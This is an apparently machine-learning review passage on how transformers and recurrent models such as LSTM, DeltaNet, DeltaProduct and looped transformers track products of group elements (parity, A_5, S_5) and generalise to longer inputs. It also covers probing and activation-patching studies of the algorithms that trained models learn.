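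### More layers for longer words

Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest number of layers needed for each word length in their three 60-element groups. The groups were A_5, addition modulo 60, and A_4 × Z_5, which combines the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. A_4 × Z_5 is non-commutative but solvable. For length n, they trained on n-letter words and all 3,600 pairs of group elements.

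Transformers needed more layers as words in A_5 grew longer, as the theory predicts. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three groups at every length tested. The test words were as long as the training words, so this experiment does not measure length generalisation. But if a four-layer transformer cannot learn 30-letter words when it trains on them, there is little reason to expect that training on 15-letter words will teach it to handle them.

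The number of layers also grew for A_4 × Z_5, although constant-depth circuits can solve its word problem. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to express such a solution, or may be able to express it but not learn it easily. A later proof that transformers can handle every solvable group weakens the first explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the proof covers only hard attention.

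Another possible explanation is that a scan needs fewer layers than the known constant-depth construction for words of up to 64 letters. The constant-depth construction takes 32 layers for A_4 × Z_5, as it does for S_4. A search for the smallest sufficient number of layers could therefore find that this number grows with word length at these lengths, even if a constant-depth solution were both expressible and learnable.

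### How many examples a transformer needs

Experimenters could in principle avoid the problem of longer words by training on every length that matters. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data this would take. They defined the minimal sample size N* as the smallest number of training examples from which a model learns a task reliably. For each sample size they tested, they trained a model with three learning rates and five random seeds, and counted the size as sufficient if any of the 15 runs brought the loss on held-out examples below 10^-4. They searched sample sizes of up to 16 million to find N*. Repeating this for different models, lengths and tasks took more than 200,000 training runs.

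Their main task was addition modulo m, where the model receives a list of numbers and computes their sum. They compared three ways of supervising it. For the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, and the formats differ as follows:

| Format | Required output |
|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 0, after the whole input |
| Chain of thought | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, written one at a time after the whole input |
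| Aligned chain of thought | Each running sum as soon as the model reads the corresponding number |

With chain of thought, the model can read its previous answers, so each new answer takes only one addition. In the aligned format, a transformer cannot read its previous answers and has to compute each running sum from the original numbers in a single pass through its layers. A recurrent model, however, can carry the running sum in its hidden state.

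The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one. For parity, which is addition modulo 2, with training lengths spread evenly from two letters up to a maximum, they needed this many examples:

| Model and format | Up to 5 letters | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, outcome only | 37 | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Transformer, chain of thought | 36 | 198 | 744 | 1,000 |
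| Transformer, aligned | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, outcome only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM, chain of thought | 45 | 692 | 13,400 | 37,100 |
| LSTM, aligned | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers in the last row are very small partly because one success in 15 is enough, so the trend is more informative. In the two formats with running sums, a longer word contains more labels, so a model that uses one rule throughout should need fewer words as the words get longer. The LSTM with aligned answers does need fewer, but the transformer needs more in every format. The LSTM does badly with chain of thought, probably because it has to remember the whole input before it starts writing.

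Format matters more for larger groups. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed 1,700 examples with chain of thought and about two million in the aligned format. It did not learn this task at all with outcome supervision.

### One letter longer

Ebrahimi and colleagues also built training sets from the shortest words up, adding words of n + 1 letters only after using all the available words of n letters. The validation words still covered the full range of lengths. This set-up also tests whether a transformer can generalise to words one letter longer than those it was trained on, which can be worked out by simple counting.

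There are 1,020 binary strings with two to nine letters. About 820 of them remain for training once a fifth are set aside for validation. To learn parity for up to ten letters, the transformer with chain of thought needed 824 examples, which is all of the shorter strings and a few with ten letters. The same thing happens with other moduli:

| Task | Shorter words available | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
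| Parity, up to 10 letters | About 820 | 824 |
| Addition modulo 5, up to 5 numbers | About 620 | 647 |
| Addition modulo 20, up to 5 numbers | At most 168,400 | 168,600 |

In each case the transformer succeeded only when the training set began to include words of the maximum length. Training on nearly 170,000 sums of two, three or four numbers did not teach it to add five numbers. For parity with up to 30 letters, there are more than a billion strings below the maximum length, but the training set was limited to 16 million examples. No transformer learned this task from shorter strings alone.

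By contrast, a recurrent model with an input-dependent update matrix, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a Dense-SSM, learned to add up to 30 numbers modulo 5 from the 25 shortest examples when given aligned answers. None of those examples can have had more than three numbers.

The criterion is strict, so a transformer that was right on most of the longer words would still fail. They also tested length generalisation directly, training each model on as many examples as possible and testing it on words twice as long as the longest in training. They scaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Transformers scored close to 0 for every modulus, length and format, so they were far from meeting the criterion. With aligned answers, the Dense-SSM scored 1.00 in almost every case, as did the LSTM except for some large moduli.

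### The sharing factor

To find out whether what a model learns at one length helps at another, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared two costs. One is the number of examples that a single model needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. The other is the total number that separate models need when each learns only one length. The sharing factor κ is the ratio

κ = (N*_2 + N*_3 + … + N*_L) / N*_joint.

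Suppose there are nine lengths, from 2 to 10, and the model needs 100 examples to learn each one separately. If it learns one rule that works at every length, examples of any length help it learn that rule, and about 100 may be enough for all nine. The sharing factor κ is then 900/100 = 9. If the model needs a separate solution for each length, training on 10-letter words doesn't help it with 7-letter words, so the joint training set needs about 100 words of each length, and κ = 900/900 = 1. A factor below 1 means that learning the lengths together takes more examples than learning them separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this destructive interference and attribute it to solutions competing for the model's capacity.

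For addition modulo 5 up to length 10, they report a factor of 0.28 for transformers with chain of thought. One can roughly reproduce this from their sample sizes. The transformer needed 33 examples when all words had five numbers and 30 when all had ten. If each of the nine lengths takes about 31 examples, the separate models need 279 in total. The joint model needed about 1,100, which gives a factor of 279/1,100, or 0.25. The LSTM with aligned answers needed 95 examples at length 5, 70 at length 10 and 107 for all lengths together, so the same estimate gives a factor of 6 or 7.

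The transformer's factor was around 1 or lower in all three formats. Mamba's was slightly better than the transformer's with outcome supervision and aligned answers, but was also well below 1 with chain of thought. The LSTM and the Dense-SSM had factors far above 1 in those first two formats, and around 1 with chain of thought. Factors were high in the same cases where models generalised successfully to double the length.

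Because addition is commutative, Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the non-commutative group S_5, with one token for each of the 120 permutations. Again, the transformer learned a largely separate solution for each length, Mamba did so to a lesser extent, and the other two recurrent models shared what they learned across lengths. Transformers based on the newer Llama 3 and Pythia designs also learned largely separate solutions, for both addition and S_5. The similarity between the two groups matters because addition modulo 5 is about as easy as a group can be for a constant-depth circuit, while S_5 is among the hardest.

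The sharing factor is based on example counts, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens inside the model. Part of the shortfall below 1 could come from how the experiment scores success. Each separate model gets its own 15 attempts, while the joint model has to master all nine lengths in a single run.

With chain of thought, the difficulty may also come from finding the right number to add. If every training word has ten numbers, the next number to add is always the same distance back in the text, and a model can learn to look that far back. If lengths vary, so does the distance, and the transformer may be learning nine distances rather than nine ways of adding. That would still be a separate solution for each length, and would also explain the failure on words twice as long, which need a distance that never occurred in training.

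In the aligned format, each answer depends only on the letters up to that point, so a model that gets every answer right in 20-letter words also gets shorter words right. For addition modulo 5, the transformer needed 9,200 examples when all words had 20 numbers and about two million when lengths varied from 2 to 20. The weights that solve the first task should also solve the second, so the extra examples reflect how hard it is for training to find those weights and cannot be explained by a need to store extra solutions.

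### Up to 64,000 assignments

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a benchmark with much longer inputs. Each problem gives starting values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, applies a series of assignments, and asks for the final values. It offers one correct and four incorrect final states, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

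The hardest class, called general finite, mixes swaps of two variables with assignments of new constants. A swap takes three assignments because it goes through a temporary variable. In one sample, the variables a, b, c and d start at 8, 11, 10 and 59. The sample first copies b into the temporary variable, which has no effect on the result, and then continues:

| Assignments | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
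| Set a to 38 | 38 | 11 | 10 | 59 |
| Swap a and c | 10 | 11 | 38 | 59 |
| Swap b and d | 10 | 59 | 38 | 11 |

The benchmark also includes three easier versions derived from each such problem. For example, one step in the first swap copies c into a, which changes a from 38 to 10. The solvable version instead adds a number to a, modulo some fixed number, to get the same result. The aperiodic version sets a to 10. In the r-trivial version, every assignment resets a variable to its starting value, so this step sets a to 8. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same positions for the assignments, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in accuracy to the type of update.

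The developers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000, 250 times the longest in training. They used one transformer with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and one with no position encoding (NoPE). They also trained Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a recurrent model that stores its state in a matrix and overwrites parts of it. One version of GDN restricts the eigenvalues of its update matrix to non-negative numbers, and the other also allows negative ones, which makes it easier to represent updates that reverse something. Hybrid models combined GDN layers with NoPE attention.

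| Model | Three easier classes | General finite |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, NoPE | Fails on longer inputs | Not fully learned at training lengths |
| Transformer, RoPE | Fails on longer inputs, but later | Not fully learned at training lengths |
| GDN, non-negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, but accuracy falls just beyond 256 |
| GDN, negative eigenvalues allowed | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, and holds to about 10 times the training length |
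| Hybrids | Near-perfect up to 64,000 | Longer range with negative eigenvalues than without |

The NoPE transformer's accuracy began to fall immediately beyond 256 assignments. With RoPE, the transformer remained accurate up to about ten times the training length, or roughly 2,500 assignments. This is much better than what Ebrahimi and colleagues found at twice the training length, but the tasks differ. In the r-trivial and aperiodic classes, a variable's final value depends only on the last assignment to it, so the model can ignore everything before that. In a group word, changing any one letter changes the product, so the model can't ignore any of them.

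The developers measured this difference as sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for the two easiest classes, 0.76 for the solvable class and 0.75 for the general one. Within the general class, problems with higher sensitivity were harder, even for models that had learned the class at training lengths. Ordering the training problems by increasing sensitivity slightly improved the RoPE transformer at training lengths and made almost no difference to the other models.

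Transformers failed to learn the general class fully even at training lengths, so their failure on longer problems in this class is not evidence about length generalisation. It is also unclear whether non-solvability causes the failure, because some problems in the general class involve swaps among only two or four variables, which generate only solvable groups. Separate results for four and eight variables would test this better.

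Two other causes are plausible. The known scan takes 37 layers for a word of 256 letters, so the transformers may have had too few layers. Their training data also gave only the final values after each complete problem, not the state after each assignment. With similar outcome supervision, Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer could not even learn parity for up to 20 letters. Liu and colleagues likewise found that transformers could fail on 100-letter words in S_5 when training hid many of the running states, while the LSTM's performance held up.

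### Position encodings, training or expressivity?

A transformer might fail on longer words because it was never trained on the later positions, because it learned a solution that works only at the training lengths, or because no choice of weights would let it solve them. The experiments distinguish these explanations fairly well for simple groups, but less well for S_5.

Position encodings could explain part of the failure of Ebrahimi and colleagues' main transformer on longer words, including those with just one extra letter. Attention ignores the order of tokens, apart from a mask that hides later ones, so most transformers add information about position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. If training words have at most ten letters, the vectors for later positions are never trained, so the model receives essentially random vectors at those positions when it reads a longer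 word.

Unfamiliar positions cannot explain all of the evidence. Liu and colleagues shifted the positions of training inputs by random amounts, so that the model had already seen every position in the longer test. This improved accuracy on longer inputs but did not make it perfect, and removing position encodings altogether had a similar effect. The benefit of removing them varies between tasks, since on StateBench the model without position encodings failed sooner than the one with RoPE. The sharing factor provides independent evidence, because Ebrahimi and colleagues measured it only on lengths in the training data. Every position was familiar, but learning one length still did little to help the transformers learn another. Their Llama and Pythia variants, which use rotary encodings, showed the same pattern.

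Limited expressivity does not explain why transformers fail to generalise on short words in simple groups. With chain of thought, Ebrahimi and colleagues' six-layer transformer learned addition modulo 5 for all lengths from 2 to 10, so one set of weights can handle both five and ten numbers. When the same model was trained only on lengths 2 to 5, it scored at chance on ten. StateBench reports a similar failure at greater lengths. Its trained transformers failed on long r-trivial problems, although even a fixed-precision transformer can in theory solve such problems at any length.

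Expressivity does become a limit on much longer words. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their A_5 results predicts that a 24-layer transformer can handle words of about 313 letters when it trains on words of that length. If the line is roughly right, such a model will fail on 3,000-letter words in a single pass, regardless of its position encodings and training data. A failure at 20 times the training length is therefore much harder to interpret than one at twice that length.

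The best remaining explanation for failures on slightly longer words is the solution that training finds. The lookup table for parity, for example, is tied to the training lengths. The choice of training data can also tie recurrent models to those lengths. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained an LSTM on parity using only five-letter words and final answers, it scored 0.09 on ten-letter words, where 0 is chance. When the training words had two to five letters, it scored 1.00. Mixing lengths this way made no difference for transformers.

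A cleaner experiment on S_5 would first train a transformer on, say, 40-letter words, to check that it has enough layers. It would then train the same architecture on words of up to 20 letters, with randomly shifted positions, and test it on 40-letter words. If the first model succeeded and the second failed, neither depth nor unfamiliar positions could explain the failure. Liu and colleagues came close to this design with parity, but not with S_5. On StateBench, the transformers had already failed at the training lengths. The best available evidence for S_5 is the sharing factor, which shows how little transformers carry over between lengths they can learn.

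## Do recurrence, repeated layers or written steps remove the length limit?

Recurrence can remove the length limit if each update is exact. Repeated layers can raise it considerably if training specifies what each repetition should compute. Writing out intermediate products makes long words much easier to learn, but models that do this still fail on words only slightly longer than those in training.

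### Swapping two objects with a matrix

A linear RNN updates its state H with a matrix A that depends on the current letter x_t:

H_t = A(x_t) H_{t−1} + B(x_t).

In DeltaNet, which Gated DeltaNet builds on, A = I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the model computes the unit vector k and the number β from the letter. This matrix multiplies anything along k by 1 − β and leaves everything perpendicular to k unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1.

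Let k = (e_i − e_j)/√2, where e_i has a 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. Then A acts on coordinates i and j with the rows (1 − β/2, β/2) and (β/2, 1 − β/2). When β = 2, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so A swaps the two entries exactly. The table shows this matrix applied twice, starting from the entries 3 and 7.

| β | 1 − β | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
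| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4, 6 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 6, 4 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 |

The sum is always 10, and each update multiplies the difference by 1 − β. Five coordinates can therefore hold an arrangement of five objects. If the model sets B to zero and chooses the right k for each swap, the arrangement stays correct after any number of swaps.

Small errors in β compound over long words. With β = 1.99, repeating the same swap 512 times shrinks the difference between the two entries to 0.6% of its original size.

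### Why negative eigenvalues matter

The original DeltaNet cannot perform the swap because it uses a sigmoid function, which keeps β between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues doubled β, which extends the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1].

They also proved that a linear RNN with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if some update matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real, which the original range excludes. If all eigenvalues are non-negative real numbers and the input consists only of 1s, the state eventually settles down or keeps growing in one direction, and with finite precision the model can no longer tell an even number of 1s from an odd number. With an eigenvalue of −1, the state can alternate for ever. For example, a single number h that starts at 0, becomes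 1 − h at every 1 and stays the same at every 0 always equals the parity of the input so far.

Grazzi and colleagues tested this on models with diagonal update matrices, the type that Mamba uses. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256 bits. Models with the original range scored at chance, while those with the extended range scored perfectly.

Parity is easier than most group words. Counting modulo 3 requires non-triangular matrices, which rules out diagonal ones. DeltaNet's matrices are non-triangular, and with the extended range a single layer can track any word whose letters are swaps. This includes the version of the S_5 task that Wang and colleagues tested their models on.

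### Several swaps per letter

A letter that moves three or more objects generally needs more than one such matrix. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies n_h of them for each letter, each with its own k and β, so the layer can apply a letter as a short sequence of swaps. Since any permutation of m objects is a product of at most m − 1 swaps, one layer can track words whose letters each move up to n_h + 1 objects. Any letter from S_5 needs at most four factors, and the model can switch off a spare factor by setting its β to 0. No factor can lengthen a vector, so the state cannot blow up on long words. The running time is proportional to n_h.

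Siems and colleagues trained models on words of 128 letters in S_3, S_4, A_5 and S_5, and found that using more factors per letter improved accuracy on longer words. A single layer with one factor learned only parity, but a single layer with more factors could learn S_4. Learning S_3 took either one layer with two factors or three layers with one factor each. They also proved that two layers with one factor each can solve S_3, so training again needed more layers than the theory requires.

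The rule of n_h + 1 objects gives enough factors, but it may give more than necessary. A_5 is also the group of rotations of an icosahedron, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections, so two factors and three coordinates are enough for A_5 in principle.

### When rounding helps

Grazzi and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model multiplies numbers without rounding the results. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that this assumption matters by constructing a Gated DeltaNet with only non-negative eigenvalues that recognises strings of even length, which is the parity problem for an input of all 1s. The construction stores every number as a multiple of 1/25 and rounds after each multiplication. Rounding makes the update slightly non-linear, so the eigenvalues alone no longer determine the result of repeating the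 update.

This may help explain why such models handled the solvable problems on StateBench on very long inputs, but nobody has shown that the trained models rely on rounding. The effect is also unreliable in practice. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained Gated DeltaNet, whose standard form has no negative eigenvalues, on parity with up to 40 bits. On 41 to 500 bits it scored 53.4%, close to chance.

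### More steps, but no more coordinates

An exact update works for any number of steps, but only for a fixed number of objects. If each of five coordinates holds one object, the state cannot represent a sixth. A more efficient layout would save at most one coordinate, because matrices that multiply exactly as the permutations in S_n do need at least n − 1 rows, which means four for S_5 and 24 for S_25.

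Designers can provide spare coordinates in advance. A state with 64 rows has room for 25 objects even if training uses only five. But the model must also produce the right k for each new swap, and training on five objects covers only the ten swaps among them. So a recurrent model's success on words 16 times longer than its training words is not evidence that it could handle a sixth object.

### Repeating the same layers

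A looped transformer can run the same block of layers more times on longer words. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) showed that repeating a layer can replace separate layers. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer run once was never right, but running it 12 times gave 99.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers. They also proved that a looped model can simulate T written steps with T loops. Their training data included sums of 32 numbers, so this experiment tests the effect of depth, not generalisation to longer inputs.

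Extra loops help on longer words only if each one does useful work. PAR, a method from Wang and colleagues, assigns each loop one move. They split the 24 layers of a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, into three groups of eight. The first group processes the prompt, the middle group runs once per move, and the last group turns the result into an answer. During training, the answer after loop k has to match the arrangement after k moves. After every loop, the method rescales the model's internal vectors to the size they had after the first loop, so they don't drift over hundreds of repetitions.

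After training with PAR on at most 32 moves in S_5, the model got all five boxes right in 99.5% of tests with 256 moves and 95.5% of tests with 512, averaged over six training runs. The recurrent design of Zhang, Feng and colleagues reached 55.7% at 512 moves. PAR starts from a pretrained model and the recurrent design does not, so the method alone may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of each part of their method in a smaller test. They trained on up to 16 moves and asked about one box after 256, where chance is 20%:

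| Training target | Rescaling | Accuracy at 256 moves, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement after k moves at loop k | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Arrangement after k moves at loop k | No | 20% |
| Final answer at every loop | Yes | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer at the last loop only | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |

Neither change is enough alone. Since all four versions use the same layers, this is good evidence that ordinary loops fail because of training and unstable repetition.

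An existing solution can also limit generalisation to longer inputs. When PAR on A_5 started from a model that could already solve up to 16 moves in a single pass, the model kept its single-pass solution and failed beyond about 1.4 times the training length. When PAR started from the original language model, it reached 16 times the training length in both runs.

PAR needs a lot of sequential computation to handle long prompts. A prompt with 512 moves passes through 4,112 layers, counting repetitions. The model must also stop at the right time, because its answer gets worse within a few extra loops. A version that learned when to stop scored 92.9% at 512 moves, close to its 93.2% when told the correct number of loops.

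The method was less reliable on larger models. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged 71.7%, 57.8% and 80.7% accuracy on one box at 256 moves, although the best run at each size scored 100%.

### Comparing looped models

He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, also trained looped transformers on S_5, and found no length generalisation at all. Their set-up differs from PAR's in several ways:

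| Model | Training words | Loops at test time | Near the training lengths | Longer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Wu, looped | 10,000, up to 40 letters | One per letter | 68.2% at 40 | 0% at 1,000 |
| He and Wu, looped | 10,000, up to 40 letters | One per eight letters | 14.4% at 40 | 0% at 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, random number of loops in training | About 400,000, up to 16 moves | Best number for each length | 55% at 32 | 20% at 64 |
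| Wang and colleagues, PAR | About 400,000, up to 16 moves | One per move | 100% at 32 | 99.3% at 128 |

He and Wu count a word as correct only if every running product is right, whereas the last two rows concern a single box, which a random guess would get right 20% of the time. Their looped models had also not mastered 40-letter words, so the failure at 1,000 letters is weak evidence about length generalisation. With 40 times as much training data, the first model might have done better at both lengths.

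An LSTM trained on the same 10,000 words got 99.9% of 40-letter words and 85.8% of 1,000-letter words completely right. If its errors were independent, the 1,000-letter result would mean about one error in 6,500 steps. The LSTM did much better than any of the paper's transformers, but its results also show that a learned recurrent update can be slightly inexact, and that the errors add up on long words.

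### Multiplying in a tree

Pert and colleagues use far fewer repetitions. Their log-depth recurrent unit combines neighbouring blocks in parallel, like the method for group products described earlier, but uses a small neural network instead of exact multiplication. They initialise the network close to ordinary addition to encourage it to learn an associative operation. A 40-letter word takes six rounds, and a 500-letter word takes only nine.

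The unit was trained on sequences of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. It scored 100% on 18 of 21 tasks and between 96.0% and 98.5% on the other three, which involve nested brackets. Training on longer examples raised these three scores to at least 99.9%. On parity, the unit scored 100% and transformers scored 49.9%. On a task that moves a marker around a ring of five places, which amounts to addition modulo 5, the unit scored 100%, an LSTM scored 60.3%, and transformers were near chance.

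The 21 tasks do not include S_5 or A_5, and both parity and the ring are commutative. S_5 would also require the learned operation to handle more combinations. A model that reads one swap at a time has to learn how ten swaps and the identity act on 120 arrangements, which makes 1,320 combinations. A tree has to combine any two blocks, each of which can produce any of the 120 arrangements, which makes 14,400. Training can still cover these easily, unlike the combinations for 25 objects.

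### Writing out each product

With chain of thought, the model writes down each running product, so each step only has to multiply the previous product by the next letter. For A_5, the multiplication table has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, which a small network can store. Each pass through the layers does a fixed amount of work, starting from the last written product, so a fixed-depth model can in principle compute the product of a word of any length.

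*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on S_5 and the three 60-element groups that Merrill and colleagues had used. Four-layer transformers that wrote every running product solved words of up to 128 letters in A_5 with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. They trained and tested each model at the same length, so the results show that written steps make long words learnable, but do not measure generalisation to longer ones.

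They also trained models without written steps, but with the correct running product as a target at every position. At 128 letters, a four-layer model trained this way could still add modulo 60 but did no better than guessing on A_5. On A_4 × Z_5 it was right 25% of the time. Further tests showed that it had learned the commutative part of the product almost perfectly and was guessing among the four answers consistent with that part. Merrill and colleagues had found that transformers needed more layers for longer words on this solvable group, and these tests show more precisely which part of the product the models miss.

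For A_5, models with two layers tracked the product correctly for about 8 letters, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own experiments predicts only 31 letters for eight layers. The two studies used different training data and accuracy thresholds, so neither set of numbers should be used as a general rule for converting layers to word length.

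He et al. tried shortening the chain by training four-layer models to write only every second product, every fourth and so on, but all of them stayed at chance. The likely cause is that a shorter chain gives the model fewer intermediate answers to learn from. Lack of depth cannot explain the failure, because four layers can track about 30 letters in one pass when every running product is a training target.

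Large pretrained models do not use written steps this reliably. He et al. gave Qwen3-32B words in A_5, described as rotations of an object, with the necessary parts of the multiplication table in the prompt. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the model was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. Beyond eight, its accuracy never exceeded 7.5%.

### A correct rule that fails on longer words

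Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined how a model with written steps computes each product. They replaced internal values with values from a different word to see which parts of the network changed the answer. The small networks in the last few layers had the largest effect, and distinct sets of neurons in them became active for different products. Prompts with different words but the same product activated nearly the same neurons, as one would expect of a finite-state machine, which keeps only its current state.

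Tests with deliberate errors in the written steps support this account. An error in an older product hardly affected the next one, but an error in the latest product reduced accuracy to 1.7%. The model was therefore using the latest product rather than recomputing the answer from the whole word.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also tested unfamiliar combinations of letters. They divided each group's elements into subsets, for example by type of permutation in A_5, and built each training word from a single subset. The transformer with written steps was still perfect on words that mixed subsets, while an LSTM failed. The transformer's success makes sense if it learned the one-step rule, because training had covered every pair of product and letter. The comparison with the LSTM is harder to interpret, because the two models received the task in different formats.

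Longer words were a different matter. They trained a model on words of up to 20 letters, without position encodings, and scored an answer as correct only if every written product was right:

| Letters | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written steps | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

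The 21st letter reduces accuracy by less than 1%, and the 25th reduces it by 63%. Every extra letter would reduce accuracy by the same proportion if each step had the same chance of error, so the chance of error rises as the word gets further from the training lengths.

Difficulty finding the next letter is a more likely cause of failure on longer words than the multiplication itself, because a longer word contains no new pairs of product and letter. The same difficulty may have held back Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers with chain of thought. If the products follow the whole word, the model must look back 25 places for a 25-letter word, which it never did in training. Placing each letter directly before its product would test this explanation by keeping the distance constant.

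Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a pretrained model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on sequences of up to 32 swaps, having it write out the arrangement after each swap. It was always right at 32 swaps, but accuracy fell to 35.6% at 64, 3.1% at 128 and chance level (0.8%) at 256. With PAR, the same language model kept its intermediate arrangements in repeated layers and was still right 95.5% of the time at 512 swaps.

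## What computation do trained transformers carry out on these words?

Transformers trained on words of 100 letters seem to multiply neighbouring blocks in a tree, as in the associative scan, and some work out the parity of the answer first. Researchers have disagreed about which algorithm a network uses even when it only has to multiply two elements and they can examine every neuron and every possible input.

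### Probing and patching

Li and colleagues generated one million different words of 100 letters in both S_3 and S_5, where each letter could be any element of the group. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 language models to give the running product after every letter, and kept a tenth of the words for analysis. Most experiments started from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, already trained to predict ordinary text.

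Researchers used two methods to look inside the trained models. The first, probing, shows what information a model's internal vectors contain. A probe is a simple classifier, here a linear one, that predicts something such as the product so far or its parity from the vector at one position after one layer. If the probe succeeds on new words, the vector contains that information, but the model may not be using it.

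Activation patching tests whether the model does use it. Li and colleagues changed the first letter of a word, which changes the answer, and ran the model on the changed word. After a chosen layer, they overwrote the vectors at the first few positions with the vectors from the original word. If this brings back the original answer, the overwritten vectors were carrying the effect of the first letter. The score for each patch is

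(D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed),

where D is the log-probability of the original word's answer minus that of the changed word's answer. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

### One word, two algorithms

Li and colleagues considered four algorithms that a transformer might use. The sequential algorithm multiplies in one more letter per layer. The parallel algorithm finds the product in a fixed number of layers, however long the word is, which can be done for S_3 by counting. The associative algorithm is the scan. The parity-associative algorithm finds the parity in a few early layers and works out the rest of the answer with a scan.

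The word r s r r s r r s in S_3 shows how the last two differ. As before, r moves the last object to the front and s swaps the first two objects. Applying the word one letter at a time turns ABC into CAB, then ACB, BAC, CBA, BCA, ABC, CAB and ACB.

The associative algorithm multiplies pairs of letters, then pairs of blocks. The parity-associative algorithm first counts the swaps. There are three, so the answer must be odd, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA. Li and colleagues do not specify how a model would choose among these, but in S_3 it could use the signed shifts from the counting method. Each swap reverses the sign of later shifts, so the eight letters contribute +1, 0, −1, −1, 0, +1, +1 and 0. The model could then add these modulo 3 in a tree.

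| Round | Blocks of letters | Associative: what each block does to ABC | Parity first: total shift of each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | ACB, BCA, CBA, ACB | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | CBA, CAB | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 1–8 | ACB | 1 |

A total shift of 1 turns ABC into CAB, and the odd parity adds a swap, which gives ACB.

The four algorithms should leave different traces. In the associative algorithm, the first letter affects the final answer through position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. A patch that restores the original answer therefore has to cover the first two positions after one layer, the first four after two and the first eight after three. The table gives the expected traces for a word of T letters and the patches for T = 8.

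| Algorithm | Running products that a probe can read after layer l | Positions to overwrite after layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About l/T of them | 2, 3, 4 |
| Parallel | Few at first, then all of them at a fixed layer | 1 until that layer, then all 8 |
| Associative | About 2^l/T of them | 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | About 2^l/T of them, but parity for all positions early on | 2, 4, 8 if the changed letter has the same parity as the original, otherwise all 8 once the model has found the parity |

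### What the trained models did

Every trained model that Li and colleagues analysed in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. Two runs that differed only in the order of their training data could follow different patterns. For every model, probing and patching indicated the same pattern.

The trained transformers showed no sign of using the sequential or parallel algorithm. The sequential algorithm needs 99 layers for 100 letters and Pythia-160M has only 12, so the absence of the parallel algorithm on S_3 is more informative.

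In the parity-first models, a probe could read the parity of the answer from early layers. After about the second layer, probes on S_3 gave the correct answer a probability of about one third, as expected from knowing the parity and guessing among the three remaining answers. The late-layer vectors for the six elements of S_3 formed a triangular prism, with the even permutations at one end and the odd ones at the other.

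These models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd letters. A head is one of several attention patterns that a layer computes in parallel. For S_5, the two clearest heads put significantly more attention on odd letters than on even ones at over 80% of word lengths, while no head in the associative models did so at more than 6%. In the associative models, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree.

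Parity is the commutative part of a product in S_3 or S_5. The models that learned parity first therefore started like the four-layer models trained on A_4 × Z_5, but then learned the rest of the product.

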